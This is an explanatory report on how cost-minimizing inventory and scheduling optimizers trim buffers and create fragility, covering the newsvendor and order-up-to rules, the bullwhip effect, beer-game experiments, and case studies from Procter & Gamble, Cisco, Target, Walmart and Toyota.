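# How efficiency optimization made logistics and inventory systems fragile

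## How inventory and scheduling optimizers work and what they leave out

Inventory optimization uses mathematics to decide how much of each product to hold, when to reorder it and how much to buy. Airlines use closely related methods to assign aircraft and crews to flights. In both cases, an optimizer (a solver, a formula or a learned policy) picks the decision that best meets a stated objective, usually minimizing expected cost, within stated constraints.

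Much of the saving comes from cutting slack, meaning stock, capacity, staff or time beyond what expected conditions require. Slack costs money every ordinary day and helps only on bad ones, so a system that minimizes cost will tend to trim it. This can make the system fragile, meaning that service drops disproportionately when conditions leave the range planners expected. The Economic Report of the President's *Building Resilient Supply Chains* (2022) argues that US firms made supply chains easier to break by removing spare stock and spare staff who had time to solve problems. Supply disruptions lowered world output by about 1 percent in 2021, according to an International Monetary Fund estimate cited in *The Law and Economics of Resilience* (2026). How much of that damage optimizers caused is harder to determine and depends on what they compute.

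### From a forecast to a decision

A retailer's automated buying system starts from a forecast. Because the system minimizes expected cost, it needs a probability for every possible level of sales rather than a single best guess, according to *Retail demand forecasting problem for an e-commerce business*, a guide from AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing arm. The objective assigns a cost to each outcome, and constraints, such as a supplier's minimum order, rule out some actions. The optimizer then returns the remaining action with the lowest expected cost.

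The scale can be very large. Xie, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *DeepStock*, describe one learned policy that since October 2025 has set the orders for every product that the Chinese company Alibaba owns and sells on its Tmall site. That means over 100,000 products in about 20 warehouses, or more than a million product-and-warehouse pairs, most of them up for review every four or seven days. Elsewhere a person often keeps the last word. Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, describe the usual arrangement as a formula that recommends and an expert who accepts, adjusts or overrides. (An override is a human decision that replaces the optimizer's recommendation.)

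Crew scheduling has the same parts but much stricter constraints. *Integrated Airline Fleet and Crew Recovery through Local Search* (de Bruin, van den Akker and colleagues, 2025) sets out a problem for the Dutch airline KLM. The decision is which aircraft and pilots take each flight, and which flights to delay or cancel. The objective adds operating costs to the costs of moving passengers to a smaller plane, delays, cancellations and missed connections. The constraints include pilots' licences, which cover only certain aircraft types, and European rules that base a pilot's required rest on the length of the duty just finished.

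### The newsvendor rule

In the simplest ordering problem, a newspaper seller must buy the day's papers before knowing how many people will want one. The mathematics goes back to 1888, when the economist Francis Edgeworth used it to work out how much cash a bank should keep for withdrawals.

Call the cost of being one unit short Cu and the cost of being one unit over Co. For a shop, Cu is the profit lost on a missed sale, and Co is what the shop paid for an unsold item less whatever it fetches on clearance. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Newsvendor Inventory Problem*, a teaching note, derives the rule by asking whether one more unit pays. Suppose the seller already holds Q units, and let F(Q) be the probability that demand is Q or less. The extra unit sells with probability 1 − F(Q) and saves Cu. It stays unsold with probability F(Q) and costs Co. So it pays as long as

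Cu × (1 − F(Q)) ≥ Co × F(Q),

which rearranges to F(Q) ≤ Cu/(Cu + Co). The seller should keep adding units until the probability of covering demand reaches Cu/(Cu + Co), a ratio that textbooks call the critical fractile.

The same note gives the example of a gift shop that buys dated silver ornaments at $55, sells them at $80 and clears the leftovers at $40. Each ornament it is short costs the shop $25 and each one left over costs $15, so the critical fractile is 0.625. Demand will be five, six, seven or eight ornaments, with probabilities of 20, 25, 30 and 25 percent. Stocking seven gives the highest expected profit, $149, compared with $142 for six and $144 for eight. A shop that follows the rule correctly will therefore still turn a customer away in one Christmas out of four.

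Suppose demand follows a normal distribution with mean 100 and standard deviation 20, Cu is 4, and Co is 1. The critical fractile is then 4/5. The 80th percentile of the normal curve lies 0.84 standard deviations above the mean, so the rule gives a stock of 100 + 0.84 × 20, or about 117. If the full harm of a shortage, including harm to people who never appear in the seller's accounts, is 99 per unit, the fractile rises to 0.99 and the right stock to about 147.

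| Cu used in the rule | Stock | Chance of a shortage | Expected cost per period if Cu is 4 | Expected cost per period if Cu is 99 | Units short if demand is 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 117 | 20% | 28 | 237 | 83 |
| 99 | 147 | 1% | 47 | 53 | 53 |

The larger stock looks wasteful on the seller's own books because it raises expected cost from 28 to 47 a period. When the full harm is included, the smaller stock costs more than four times as much as the larger one. In both rows, the optimizer correctly minimizes the costs it was given.

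Both stocks would fall short if demand reached 200, but for a different reason. That level is five standard deviations above the mean, and the fitted normal curve gives demand that high a chance of about one in 3.5 million per period. The rule would stock 200 only if a shortage cost about 3.5 million times as much as a leftover. If demand does reach 200, the more likely explanation is that the curve understated the chance of surges, and no reasonable shortage cost would have led the rule to stock enough.

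The two errors also interact, in a way that is easy to miss. Suppose that a surge to 200 really comes in one period out of 50, and an analyst corrects the forecast to include it. With Cu at 4 the recommended stock moves from 117 to 118. The seller now knows about the surge and rationally ignores it. With Cu at 99 the recommended stock jumps to 200. A better forecast by itself would have changed almost nothing, and neither would a better price with the old forecast have reached 200. (Robust optimization, which plans against the worst case in a chosen set, is one attempt to get around the need for a surge probability.)

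### Safety stock and the order-up-to rule

Most goods don't expire overnight, and most orders take time to arrive. The delay between placing an order and receiving the goods is the lead time. A firm that reviews its stock every r days, with a lead time of L days, has to cover demand over r + L days with each decision, because nothing it orders later can arrive sooner. If daily demand has mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the days are independent, then demand over that stretch has mean (r + L)μ and standard deviation σ√(r + L). The square root appears because variances add and standard deviations don't. Willems (2001), in *Inventory Basics*, a note that grew out of lectures at MIT, accordingly sets the target at

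B = (r + L)μ + zσ√(r + L).

The second term is safety stock, the inventory a firm holds above expected demand to cover ordinary variation. The safety factor z corresponds to the 0.84 used above. A z of 1.645 gives a 95 percent chance of not running out during a cycle, and a z of 3 gives a 99.9 percent chance.

Safety stock can be small, as Willems's example of a plastic bottle maker shows. The firm sells 200 bottles a day, with a standard deviation of about 11. It orders pellets every ten working days and waits five days for delivery. It is conservative about inventory, so it uses a z of 2. Its safety stock is enough pellets for 85 bottles, less than half a day of sales. If the truck comes one day late, the firm will typically run out. The formula is working correctly, since the note assumes reliable replenishment and the safety stock covers only variation in demand.

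Firms apply the target through an order-up-to rule. Each period, they order enough to bring stock on hand plus stock on order, minus backlog, up to B. With the demand from the earlier example, an order every period and a lead time of four periods, the target is 500 + 0.84 × 20 × √5, or about 538. If the firm has 120 units on hand, 320 on order and no backlog, it orders 98.

According to *Operational Research* (2023), a survey of the field, the order-up-to rule is exactly optimal when demand is stationary and independent from period to period, the lead time is constant, orders carry no fixed cost, and customers who find the shelf empty wait for the next delivery. The target then has the newsvendor form, with demand over the lead time in place of a single day's demand. The last condition often fails in real shops, because customers who find no toothpaste buy it somewhere else. *Deep Inventory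 Management* (2022), which describes work on ordering at Amazon, notes that order-up-to rules implicitly assume that customers will wait. When sales are lost and lead times are long, the exact optimum is impractical to compute, so firms use the rule as an approximation, sometimes with a cap on the size of each order.

### Who sets the price of a shortage

An accountant can find Co by adding up capital, storage and markdowns. Cu is mostly a guess, partly because a customer who meets an empty shelf often leaves no record. Xie and colleagues explain that Alibaba gave up on pricing the two directly. It instead trains its policy on two quantities it can measure, the share of days that end in a stockout and the average time a unit sits in the warehouse, and uses a weight to set the trade-off between them. In one internal test, a one-point cut in the stockout rate counted as much as a cut of about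 two days in warehouse time. People chose that weight, and it determines how much buffer stock the policy holds.

Other firms set a service target without stating a shortage cost, but the target implies one. In the one-period rule, a target of 98 percent availability implies that being one unit short costs 49 times as much as having one left over. AWS suggests planning for around the 90th percentile of demand for products that a shop almost never wants to run out of, and a lower percentile for goods with easy substitutes, such as pencils. These choices are judgments about customers, and the calculation uses them as fixed inputs.

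Sometimes the thin margin comes from a management target rather than a solver. The Economic Report of the President describes purchasing agents whose employers reward them only for lowering quoted prices, and executives whose pay depends on earnings per share or return on equity. Longer lead times and exposure to disruption are hard to express in dollars, so companies leave them out when comparing suppliers. Such a target is a narrow metric, meaning an objective or management target that omits something the operator or the public cares about. The spread of just-in-time production, in which inputs arrive shortly before use so that companies hold little stock, is partly an example. The White House's *Supply Chain Resilience* (2023) says that many companies began adopting it in the 1970s, and that efficiency gains in supply chains sometimes reduced resilience.

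*The Law and Economics of Resilience* argues that even a firm that prices its own losses perfectly will leave out other people's, a gap it calls the resilience externality. A reliable supplier benefits its customers, their customers and the wider economy, but it can't charge for all of that benefit, and when it fails it doesn't pay for all of the harm. After the 2011 earthquake in Japan, US affiliates of Japanese firms found almost no substitutes for the missing parts, and their output fell roughly one for one with their imports. When a parts maker decides how much to keep in reserve, its cost of running short (Cu) includes its own lost margin on the part but not its customer's losses from a stopped assembly line.

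Firms could also, in principle, hold too much inventory. A firm that stays open while its rivals are shut takes their customers, and that gain is a transfer from the rivals, not a benefit to society. *The Law and Economics of Resilience* judges that firms usually underinvest nonetheless, but acknowledges that direct evidence is scant. Capponi, Du and Stiglitz (2024) reach a similar conclusion, using a formal model to show that suppliers with market power build too little capacity. The shortfall persists even without rare, large shocks, so the underpricing of shortages is not limited to events like pandemics. But a model can show the direction of an error without showing its size, and theorems on omitted variables have the same limit. The gap between 4 and 99 in the worked example is an illustration, and for most products nobody has measured the real gap.

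### Four routes to fragility

Buffers can be too thin because the objective sets too low a penalty for shortages. Most people who blame efficiency have this in mind, but a cut in stock is weak evidence for it. In April 2025, Alibaba's new policy reduced the time goods sat in the warehouse by about two days for domestic goods and one for international goods, with no distinguishable change in stockouts. The company estimated that this cut inventory by 350 million yuan out of an assumed 5 billion. Those figures suggest that some of the old stock was waste. However, the test covers one ordinary month, and the policy is retrained about every six weeks on the latest 90 days of data, so a crisis drops out of the training set within a season. The benefit Alibaba reports, 13.3 million yuan a year, is the saved cost of capital. It leaves out the protection the removed stock would have given in a bad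 year, which may have been worth close to nothing or quite a lot.

Even a buffer sized using accurate costs fails if the model behind it no longer matches actual conditions. Distribution shift is a change in conditions that makes the data behind a forecast a poor guide to the present. Suppose a firm forecasts by averaging all past sales, and its sales double after 20 periods at around 100. Five periods later, the average is only about 120, while sales are around 200.

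The order-up-to rule handles shifts in supply worse than shifts in demand. In the example above, suppose the carrier loses the order for 98 units and nobody corrects the records. Those units stay in the "on order" column for good, so every later order leaves the true total of stock on hand and on order 98 units below target, and the safety stock was only 38. Baek and colleagues measured this sort of failure on 1,320 simulated ordering problems, some built from the clothing retailer H&M's sales data. They scored each method by its profit as a share of what a seller would earn by meeting all demand with no leftovers. A capped order-up-to rule averaged about 0.59 when lead times were fixed, but 0.154 when each order had an equal chance of arriving after one, two or three periods or never. Part of that drop occurred because a quarter of all orders never arrived. But a method that could detect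 missing shipments scored 0.385 on the same problems, so a good part of the loss came from the rule. Xie and colleagues give a milder warning about their own policy, which trains on fixed lead times and could hold too little stock if real ones turned out highly random, though they say that in their experience the simpler model has been worth it.

Optimizers can also destabilize one another. A wholesaler's demand depends on its customers' ordering rules, but the newsvendor derivation assumes that demand is unaffected by what the seller does. If retailers respond to late deliveries by ordering more, a shortage at the wholesaler raises its demand, and a distribution fitted to past orders reflects how retailers ordered in calmer times. Even when each firm follows a sensible policy, orders can swing more widely at every step up the chain, which is the bullwhip effect. Emergency plans can conflict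 in a similar way if ten factories count on the same backup supplier, which may not be able to supply them all at once.

Airlines plan tight schedules and rely on a second optimizer to repair them when a storm or a shortage of pilots disrupts them. *Disruption Management in Airline Operations* (2025) describes the crew part of the task as finding a legal crew for every flight at the lowest total disruption cost. The options are to swap crews, fly crew members as passengers to where they are needed, or cancel a flight when no legal crew exists. The number of combinations grows very fast with the number of broken assignments, but de Bruin and colleagues put the time limit at a few minutes, because airports, ground staff and air traffic control all have to adjust to the new plan. Their method takes under 30 seconds on average. Another recent method, which also respects the full European rest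 rules, took 79 minutes on schedules of up to 467 flights.

Most airlines use tools that repair aircraft and crew schedules separately, so a delay that suits the aircraft plan can push the assigned pilots past their legal hours. Reserve crews are the airline's safety stock, but de Bruin and colleagues leave them out of their model because none are likely to be left in heavier disruptions. The recovery tool is therefore weakest in those disruptions, when the airline needs it most. De Bruin and colleagues also found that earlier research focused on reduced airport capacity and paid hardly any attention to crews or aircraft that become unexpectedly unavailable.

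### When to blame the optimizer

Even the best possible inventory policy can run short, so an empty shelf alone doesn't show that someone cut stock too far. Under the newsvendor rule, a critical fractile of 0.8 means that the best policy runs short in a fifth of all periods. Stocking 200 units in the worked example to avoid shortages would leave about 100 unsold in a typical period and, with Cu at 4, cost more than three times as much as stocking 117.

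The history of US inventories gives a second reason for caution. Horwich (2022), in *Death to inventories! (Long live inventories.)*, reports for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis that stocks fell through the 1990s and into the mid-2000s, as the usual story has it, but then rose from about 2004 in nearly every industry. Manufacturers were buying more from China, and because shipments took about 30 days at sea and were often delayed, they held extra goods as insurance. Firms that had spent 15 years adding stock still ran out during the pandemic. "You don't insure for the worst case," the economist Maria Jose Carreras Valle told Horwich, because doing so would be incredibly costly. The shortages are hard to reconcile with the claim that firms cut their buffers to nothing, but they are compatible with buffers that were growing and still too small.

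A charge of over-optimization needs answers to three questions.

1. Did an optimizer or its target set the thin margin?
2. Did the harm run through that margin?
3. Did a comparable operator with more slack do better?

A margin can be attributed to optimization if a formula, a solver or a bonus scheme produced it. Many thin margins have other causes, such as a lack of cash, a regulator's limit or a supplier's monopoly. The effect of the solver should also be distinguished from the effect of its target. If a purchasing department picked the cheapest supplier because its bonuses depended on price, better software with the same target would have picked the same supplier faster.

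Comparing the size of a shock with the largest buffer a firm might plausibly have held is often enough to show whether a thin buffer caused the harm. If a factory held two days of parts when a flood closed it for three months, an optimizer may well have set that stock level, but holding two weeks of parts would have changed very little.

The best evidence comes from comparing a firm with one that keeps more slack, but it is also the hardest to get, because firms that pay for slack tend to differ in other ways too. *The Law and Economics of Resilience* cites research on clothing importers by Julia Cajal-Grossi and colleagues, who found that buyers in long-term relationships with their suppliers paid higher markups, got more reliable service and saw their imports fall less steeply when COVID-19 struck. The higher markups seem to have paid for slack that helped in the pandemic, but the suppliers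 in those relationships may also have been better run to begin with. The network-equipment maker Cisco offers weaker evidence. After Hurricane Katrina left it unable to keep up with $1 billion of new orders, the company invested in backup suppliers and in tracking its parts, and when the 2011 tsunami hit Japan it identified more than 300 affected suppliers and 7,000 parts within 12 hours. Without a similar company that skipped the investment, there is no way to tell how much it contributed to Cisco's recovery.

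## The bullwhip effect, from Procter and Gamble to the retail glut of 2022

Babies use diapers at a steady rate, and retail sales of Pampers vary only modestly. Some years before 1995, logistics executives at Procter & Gamble (P&G), the maker of Pampers, noticed that distributors' orders varied far more than sales did. P&G's own orders for materials from suppliers such as 3M varied even more. The company called this pattern the bullwhip effect.

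Reese (1995) recorded the Stanford researcher Seungjin Whang telling the P&G story, and Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang (1997) opened an article for managers, *The Bullwhip Effect in Supply Chains*, with it. Their account gives no order figures, so we can't tell from it how large P&G's problem was, but it does cite industry studies that found more than 100 days' supply of groceries between the factory and the shelf. Firms held part of that stock to protect themselves against swings that other firms in the chain had created. Orders can swing like this even when every firm in the chain orders sensibly, so the swings don't show that any one firm optimized badly.

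### Four sensible rules that amplify orders

The order-up-to rule doesn't amplify swings in demand by itself. A shop with a fixed target that sells 40 units orders 40 units, so its supplier sees exactly what customers bought. *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain* (Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang, 1997), the mathematical companion to the managers' article, starts from this case. It assumes that past sales don't help predict future sales, the supplier never runs short, placing an order has no fixed cost, and the purchase price stays the same. The paper then drops these conditions one at a time, and in each case a buyer who minimizes its own costs places orders that vary more than its sales.

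The first condition fails when high sales today make high sales tomorrow more likely. A shop that has a good week should then replace what it sold and also raise its target. Lee and colleagues write demand as D(t) = d + ρD(t−1) + u(t), where ρ, between 0 and 1, is the share of one period's demand that carries over to the next, and u is random noise with variance σ². For a retailer that waits v periods for delivery and orders optimally, they show that

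Var(orders) = Var(demand) + 2ρ(1 − ρ^(v+1))(1 − ρ^(v+2))σ² / [(1 + ρ)(1 − ρ)²].

With ρ at 0.5, orders have 1.75 times the variance of demand if delivery takes no time, and about 2.8 times if it takes three periods. The proof assumes that the retailer can return surplus stock for free, but this assumption matters little when demand is large relative to its noise. The retailer already has the correct model of demand and the lowest possible cost, so better forecasting software wouldn't make its orders less variable.

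Order batching comes from the fixed costs of paperwork and trucks. P&G estimated that each invoice cost $35 to $75 to process, and a full truckload costs much less per unit than a partial one, so buyers place fewer, larger orders. If 20 shops each sell 10 units a day on average, with a standard deviation of 3, and each orders once every five working days, their supplier receives orders for 200 units a day on average, whatever days the shops choose. According to Lee and colleagues' formulas, the standard deviation of the supplier's daily orders is about 13 if the shops spread their order days evenly, about 90 if they choose days at random, and 400 if they all order on Monday. Buyers commonly order at the same time, partly because many factories run their planning software on the same monthly cycle. Lee and colleagues mention manufacturers that receive more than 70 percent of a month's orders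 in its last week.

Rationing gives buyers a reason to order more than they need. Suppose a factory has 100 units and divides them in proportion to orders. Two shops that each need 80 and order 80 would get 50 apiece. If one of them orders 120, it gets 60 and the other gets 40. If both order 120, each gets 50 again, but the factory receives orders for 240 units when the shops need only 160. Hewlett-Packard had this problem with its LaserJet III printer. Orders surged when the company began rationing, its managers couldn't tell which were real, and many resellers cancelled once supply recovered. The surplus stock and unneeded capacity cost Hewlett-Packard millions of dollars.

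Investors can misread such orders too. Motorola couldn't meet demand for mobile phones at Christmas in 1992 and 1993, so distributors protected themselves by ordering far too many in late 1994. Motorola reported record earnings for that quarter, but its shares then fell almost 10 percent when investors realized dealers had more phones than they could sell.

Price promotions have a similar effect without any shortage. A shop that expects the wholesale price to move up and down should stock up when the price is low and run its stock down when the price is high. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, the best stock target is 100 units at the low price and 30 at the high one, so steady sales produce one large order followed by several periods with none. They cite estimates that distributors bought ahead of need in 80 percent of their transactions with grocery manufacturers, and that this practice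 accounted for $75 billion to $100 billion of inventory.

In all four situations, the buyer counts its own costs but not the supplier's overtime, idle production lines and rush freight. The buyer's objective is as narrow as the parts maker's in the previous section, but here the neglected party is the supplier, and the harm occurs in ordinary years as well as in crises.

### How quickly the swings grow

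Many firms don't know their average demand and have to estimate it from recent sales. *The Bullwhip Effect*, a book chapter by Chen, Drezner and colleagues related to their well-known 2000 article, works out how this affects orders. The retailer in their model averages the last p periods of sales, multiplies that average by L (the lead time plus one period) to get its target, and orders up to that target. Customer demand is in fact stable and independent from one period to the next.

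Each order replaces the last period's sales and adds any change in the target. When a new sales figure enters the average, the oldest one drops out, so the target moves by L/p times the difference between the two. That gives

order = (1 + L/p) × newest demand − (L/p) × demand dropping out.

The two demand figures are independent, so their variances add:

Var(orders)/Var(demand) = (1 + L/p)² + (L/p)² = 1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p².

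If the retailer also holds safety stock based on an estimated standard deviation, that estimate fluctuates too, and the ratio is at least this large.

Suppose that L is 2, p is 5, and sales have been steady at 100 units. Sales then rise to 110 for one period. The average rises by 2 and the target by 4, so the shop orders 114. Sales and orders then return to 100 until the 110 drops out of the average, when the target falls by 4 and the shop orders 96. The supplier sees a rise of 14 followed by a dip of 4, though sales only rose once, by 10. The squares of the two changes in orders add up to 212, compared with 100 for the change in sales, which matches the formula's ratio of 2.12.

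Simchi-Levi's *Analysis of Inventory Models with Limited Demand Information* extends the result to longer chains. If each firm forecasts from the orders it receives, the ratios multiply, and over four stages the bound is 2.12 to the fourth power, or about 20. If every firm instead sees what customers buy and uses the same forecast, the lead times add, and the formula gives about 9 for a total L of 8.

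| L per stage | Periods averaged (p) | One stage | Four stages, each forecasting from orders | Four stages, all seeing customer demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 2.12 | 20.2 | 9.3 |
| 2 | 20 | 1.22 | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| 1 | 5 | 1.48 | 4.8 | 3.9 |

The first row supports the usual argument for sharing sales data. The other two suggest that sharing is often the weaker remedy. When firms average over 20 periods, their forecasts barely change, and sharing data gains them almost nothing. Cutting L from 2 to 1, so that an order placed at the close of one period arrives at the start of the next, reduces the swings more than sharing does, even if no firm shares its data.

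A fixed target would remove the amplification entirely in this model because underlying demand never shifts, but a real firm can't count on that. After a lasting jump in sales, a 20-period average takes 20 periods to catch up fully, and a fixed target never does. Slow forecasts therefore make orders steadier but prolong shortages or gluts when conditions change.

### The beer game

The formulas describe firms that follow a rule exactly, which people don't do. In *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, Sterman (1987) used an MIT classroom exercise called the beer game to study how people actually order. (Later researchers usually cite the journal version, Sterman (1989).) Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week they fill the orders they receive and decide how much to order from the next player up. Orders and shipments both take time to arrive, players may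 not talk to one another, and only the retailer sees what customers want. Holding a case of beer costs $0.50 a week and owing one costs $1.00. Customers want four cases a week for the first four weeks and eight a week after that.

Teams' costs averaged ten times those of a simple ordering rule that Sterman tuned by simulation. The variance of factory orders averaged 5.5 times that of retailers' orders. Factory orders peaked at an average of 32 cases a week around week 20, long after the only change in demand. Most players blamed outside events for swings they had produced themselves. The sample is small, since Sterman kept only 11 of 48 games after checking the players' bookkeeping, but the pattern was similar across those 11.

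Sterman attributed the swings mainly to players' failure to account fully for beer they had ordered but not yet received. He compared the mistake to a diner ordering another meal every time the waiter passes because the first one hasn't arrived. He fitted an ordering rule to each player's decisions and estimated that players took account of only 34 percent of the beer on its way to them, whereas an order-up-to rule counts all of it.

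Lee and colleagues argued instead that Sterman's players were reasonable to treat a large order as a sign of rising demand, because they didn't know how customers would behave. If people misjudge delays, companies should train them or automate the decision, but if people are responding sensibly to poor information and awkward prices, companies need to change the information and the prices.

Croson and Donohue (2006) tested this in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect* by removing all four of Lee and colleagues' causes, so that a rational player had no reason to amplify swings in orders. Each seller had a single customer and the factory had unlimited capacity, so nobody had to compete for scarce stock. Orders carried no fixed cost, and prices never changed. They also told everyone that weekly demand was equally likely to be any whole number from zero to eight, and left this written on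 the board throughout.

The 44 students, in 11 teams, still amplified orders. According to the 2003 version of the paper, the variance of orders rose in 82 percent of the steps from one player to the next. The average variance at the factory was about 5.4 times that at the retailer, close to Sterman's figure. Five teams of logistics professionals got similar results in a less formal session, although they were unpaid volunteers and many already knew the game.

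Some players might still have struggled with random demand, so Croson, Donohue and colleagues (2012), in *Order Stability in Supply Chains*, fixed demand at four cases a week, told everyone, and quizzed them to check that they understood. The game began in balance, so each player could achieve the best result by ordering four cases every week. None of the ten teams stayed close to that pattern. After the researchers removed two extreme teams, variability still rose in 79 percent of steps, and the factory's largest order averaged 215 cases. Some players said they knew that four was the right order but didn't trust their teammates to know it, so they ordered extra as protection. Their suppliers started with no spare stock, so the extra orders immediately put those suppliers behind.

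When the researchers told every player the optimal rule, the swings shrank but didn't disappear, and most players still gave too little weight to goods on order. These experiments show that human error alone can produce the bullwhip effect. They don't contradict Lee and colleagues' theorems, and the effect in a real supply chain can come both from human error and from the causes those theorems describe. Croson and Donohue note that the results also favour software, because an automated rule keeps track of what it has ordered. (Language models are a less reliable substitute. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) found that their orders in the game can vary widely from run to run.) But an automated rule will still forecast, fill trucks, exploit promotions and compete for scarce stock if its objective rewards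 doing so.

### How common the effect is outside the laboratory

Gérard Cachon, Taylor Randall and Glen Schmidt looked for the bullwhip effect in US industry data in 2007 and found less of it than people expected from the theory. They counted an industry as amplifying if the goods flowing into it varied more than its sales. Wholesale industries generally amplified, but most retail and manufacturing industries did not. Seasonality explained much of the difference. Industries with strong seasons tended to smooth demand, as a toy factory does when it produces steadily all year for a Christmas rush.

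In 2012, Robert Bray and Haim Mendelson examined quarterly accounts from 4,689 US public companies, covering 1974 to 2008, and found that about two-thirds amplified the variability of demand. The average amplification was about 16 percent of demand variability, and the median was about 7 percent. The average was a third lower after 1994 than before.

The two studies are easier to reconcile than they appear because an industry total combines many firms, and one firm's surge can cancel another's pause. Croson and colleagues also cite work by Li Chen and Hau Lee showing that whether researchers detect the effect can depend on the length of the period over which they add up orders. For example, a shop that orders every Monday looks erratic in daily data but steady in quarterly data.

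Even so, 16 percent is far below the 112 percent increase that the formula gives for a single stage with L at 2 and p at 5. Company accounts probably understate the swings a factory manager sees, because combining thousands of products hides the swings in any one of them. But they also suggest that the beer game overstates the usual size of the problem, since real firms can hold extra stock, talk to their customers and learn from last year's mistakes.

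### Cisco's write-down in 2001

In the quarter that ended in April 2001, the network-equipment maker Cisco took a $2.25 billion charge for excess inventory. Its revenue had just fallen about 30 percent in three months as the internet boom ended. During the boom, parts had been scarce and customers had faced long waits, so Cisco had built up stock and committed to buying more.

Duplicate orders inflated the demand Cisco saw. Customers facing a long wait ordered similar equipment from Cisco and its rivals, intending to keep whichever arrived first. The same thing happened further up the chain, according to Paul Kaihla's 2002 account in the magazine Business 2.0. Several contract manufacturers would compete for a single Cisco order, and each would try to reserve enough scarce parts to fill all of it, so a chip supplier could count the same router two or three times. Both the customers and the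 manufacturers were playing the rationing game that Lee and colleagues had described four years earlier.

Cisco was well known at the time for software that showed managers orders and finances almost immediately, but the speed didn't help because the orders were misleading. Scott Berinato reported in CIO magazine in 2001 that Cisco had never modelled what would happen if growth stopped. That was a failure of management judgment more than of software. People chose to assume that growth would continue and to treat the order book as demand, and even a perfect solver given the same inputs would have led Cisco to buy the parts.

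No public breakdown divides the $2.25 billion among these causes. The collapse in real demand must explain much of it, since rivals such as Nortel and Lucent, which did not have Cisco's systems, also wrote off inventory that year. Contrary to the usual story about efficiency, Cisco was caught with too much stock, after a period in which running short had looked like the more expensive mistake.

### Target and Walmart in 2022

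Twenty-one years later, two large US retailers made a similar mistake at the other end of the supply chain. At the end of April 2022, Target held $15.1 billion of inventory, 43 percent more than a year earlier, although its quarterly revenue had grown only 4 percent. Walmart's inventory was up about 32 percent. These comparisons overstate the surplus somewhat, because prices had risen and stocks had been unusually low in the spring of 2021.

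Customers had bought furniture, appliances and televisions heavily during the pandemic, and in 2022 they moved their spending towards travel, food and fuel. Target's chief executive, Brian Cornell, said the company had not expected the shift to be so large. Slow shipping made the error worse because retailers had to order much further ahead than usual, when they could barely predict the season's demand. In the formula, the lead time L had risen just as recent sales became a poor guide to future ones.

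In June 2022, Target announced markdowns and order cancellations, and cut its forecast operating margin for the quarter from about 5 percent to about 2 percent. The actual margin was 1.2 percent. Target later cancelled more than $1.5 billion of autumn orders for non-essential goods, and Walmart cancelled billions of dollars' worth of orders.

Those cancellations were the clearest example of the bullwhip effect in this episode. A retailer with too many patio chairs has made a forecasting error, and it amplifies that error when it suddenly cuts its orders to suppliers. Both companies' total sales were still growing when they cancelled orders, so some of their suppliers faced a much sharper fall in demand than the retailers did.

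The evidence for duplicate orders is weaker for these two retailers than for Cisco. Both mainly blamed changed demand, early ordering and late deliveries. They haven't published enough to show how much software, rather than buyers, set the order quantities. Either way, a forecast fitted to sales in 2020 and 2021 would have been too high, so the problem was primarily a distribution shift and secondarily a failure of optimization. Management still chose to bet heavily on the boom lasting.

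### What the corrections achieved

Lee and colleagues matched each cause to a remedy, and several companies were already trying them by the mid-1990s. IBM, Hewlett-Packard and Apple required resellers to report what they sold. P&G gave discounts on mixed truckloads of its products, so that customers could order each one more often, and scheduled deliveries to spread orders across the week. General Motors allocated scarce cars according to dealers' past sales, so dealers gained nothing by exaggerating their orders. Some computer makers and retailers used contracts that let a buyer change its forecast by up to 30 percent at the first revision and 15 percent at the second, after which the order became binding.

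Sharing data has the best experimental evidence, but its effect is modest. In Croson and Donohue's second study, another 44 students played the same game but could see everyone's inventory. The median variance of orders fell from 17.3 to 13.2, a difference that just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056). Players near the factory got most of the benefit. Players still gave too little weight to goods on order.

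Katok and Hyndman (2023), in *Replication Report for "Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect"*, repeated the comparison with far more students. With shared information, the median variance was 36 percent lower at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, a significant difference (p = 0.048), and 14 percent lower at the University of Texas at Dallas, which could easily have been chance (p = 0.221). A few players at both sites placed enormous orders, which at Wisconsin made the average variance higher with shared information than without it. Shared data probably helps a typical team a little, but it doesn't prevent occasional extreme orders.

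Supplier-managed stock goes further by letting the supplier see the customer's sales and inventory and decide what to send, so one forecast replaces two. P&G used this arrangement for diapers with 3M and Walmart. Lee and colleagues report that inventory reductions of up to 25 percent were common in such partnerships. That figure measures stock rather than the variability of orders, and it comes from companies that chose to take part, without a comparison group. As with Alibaba's cut in inventory, it is also unclear how much of the removed stock was waste.

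P&G's attempt at steadier prices is even harder to judge. Over about three years it cut list prices by 12 to 24 percent and sharply reduced its promotions to retailers. In 1994 it reported its highest profit margins in 21 years and gains in market share. But P&G was changing its ordering and billing at the same time, so the pricing change can't explain all of the improvement. The rest of the industry moved slowly. Between 1991 and 1994, trade deals fell only from 50 to 47 percent of grocery promotion budgets.

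Some of these remedies are also efficiency measures. Lee and colleagues recommend just-in-time replenishment because frequent small deliveries shorten lead times and break up large batches. A leaner supply chain can therefore have steadier orders in normal conditions but hold less stock for an emergency.

Extra stock can also make orders steadier. In their last experiment, Croson and colleagues kept demand constant and gave every player 12 cases of beer at the start. Order swings and costs both fell significantly compared with teams that started with none, the theoretical optimum. Under standard theory, the extra cases are pure waste because there is no uncertainty about customer demand to insure against. But the theory assumes that everyone orders correctly, and the extra beer protected players from one another's mistakes.

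## Toyota, its rivals and the shortages of car chips

Toyota made just-in-time production famous. But when a shortage of computer chips began closing car plants in early 2021, Toyota had months of chips in reserve, unlike many of its rivals. It had started building that reserve after an earthquake in 2011.

### The earthquake of 2011

The earthquake and tsunami of March 11, 2011 left most of Toyota's assembly plants undamaged because they are far from Japan's north-east coast. A shortage of parts still forced Toyota to close all its Japanese plants for two weeks, and in April its output in Japan was 78 percent lower than a year earlier.

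*Implications of the Tohoku earthquake for Toyota's coordination mechanism* (Matsuo, 2015) examines one of the missing parts, the microcontroller, a small chip that controls functions such as fuel injection. Cars then contained about 50 each. The chipmaker Renesas made a fifth of the world's automotive microcontrollers at one plant, Naka, where the earthquake brought down walls and ceilings and damaged hundreds of precision machines.

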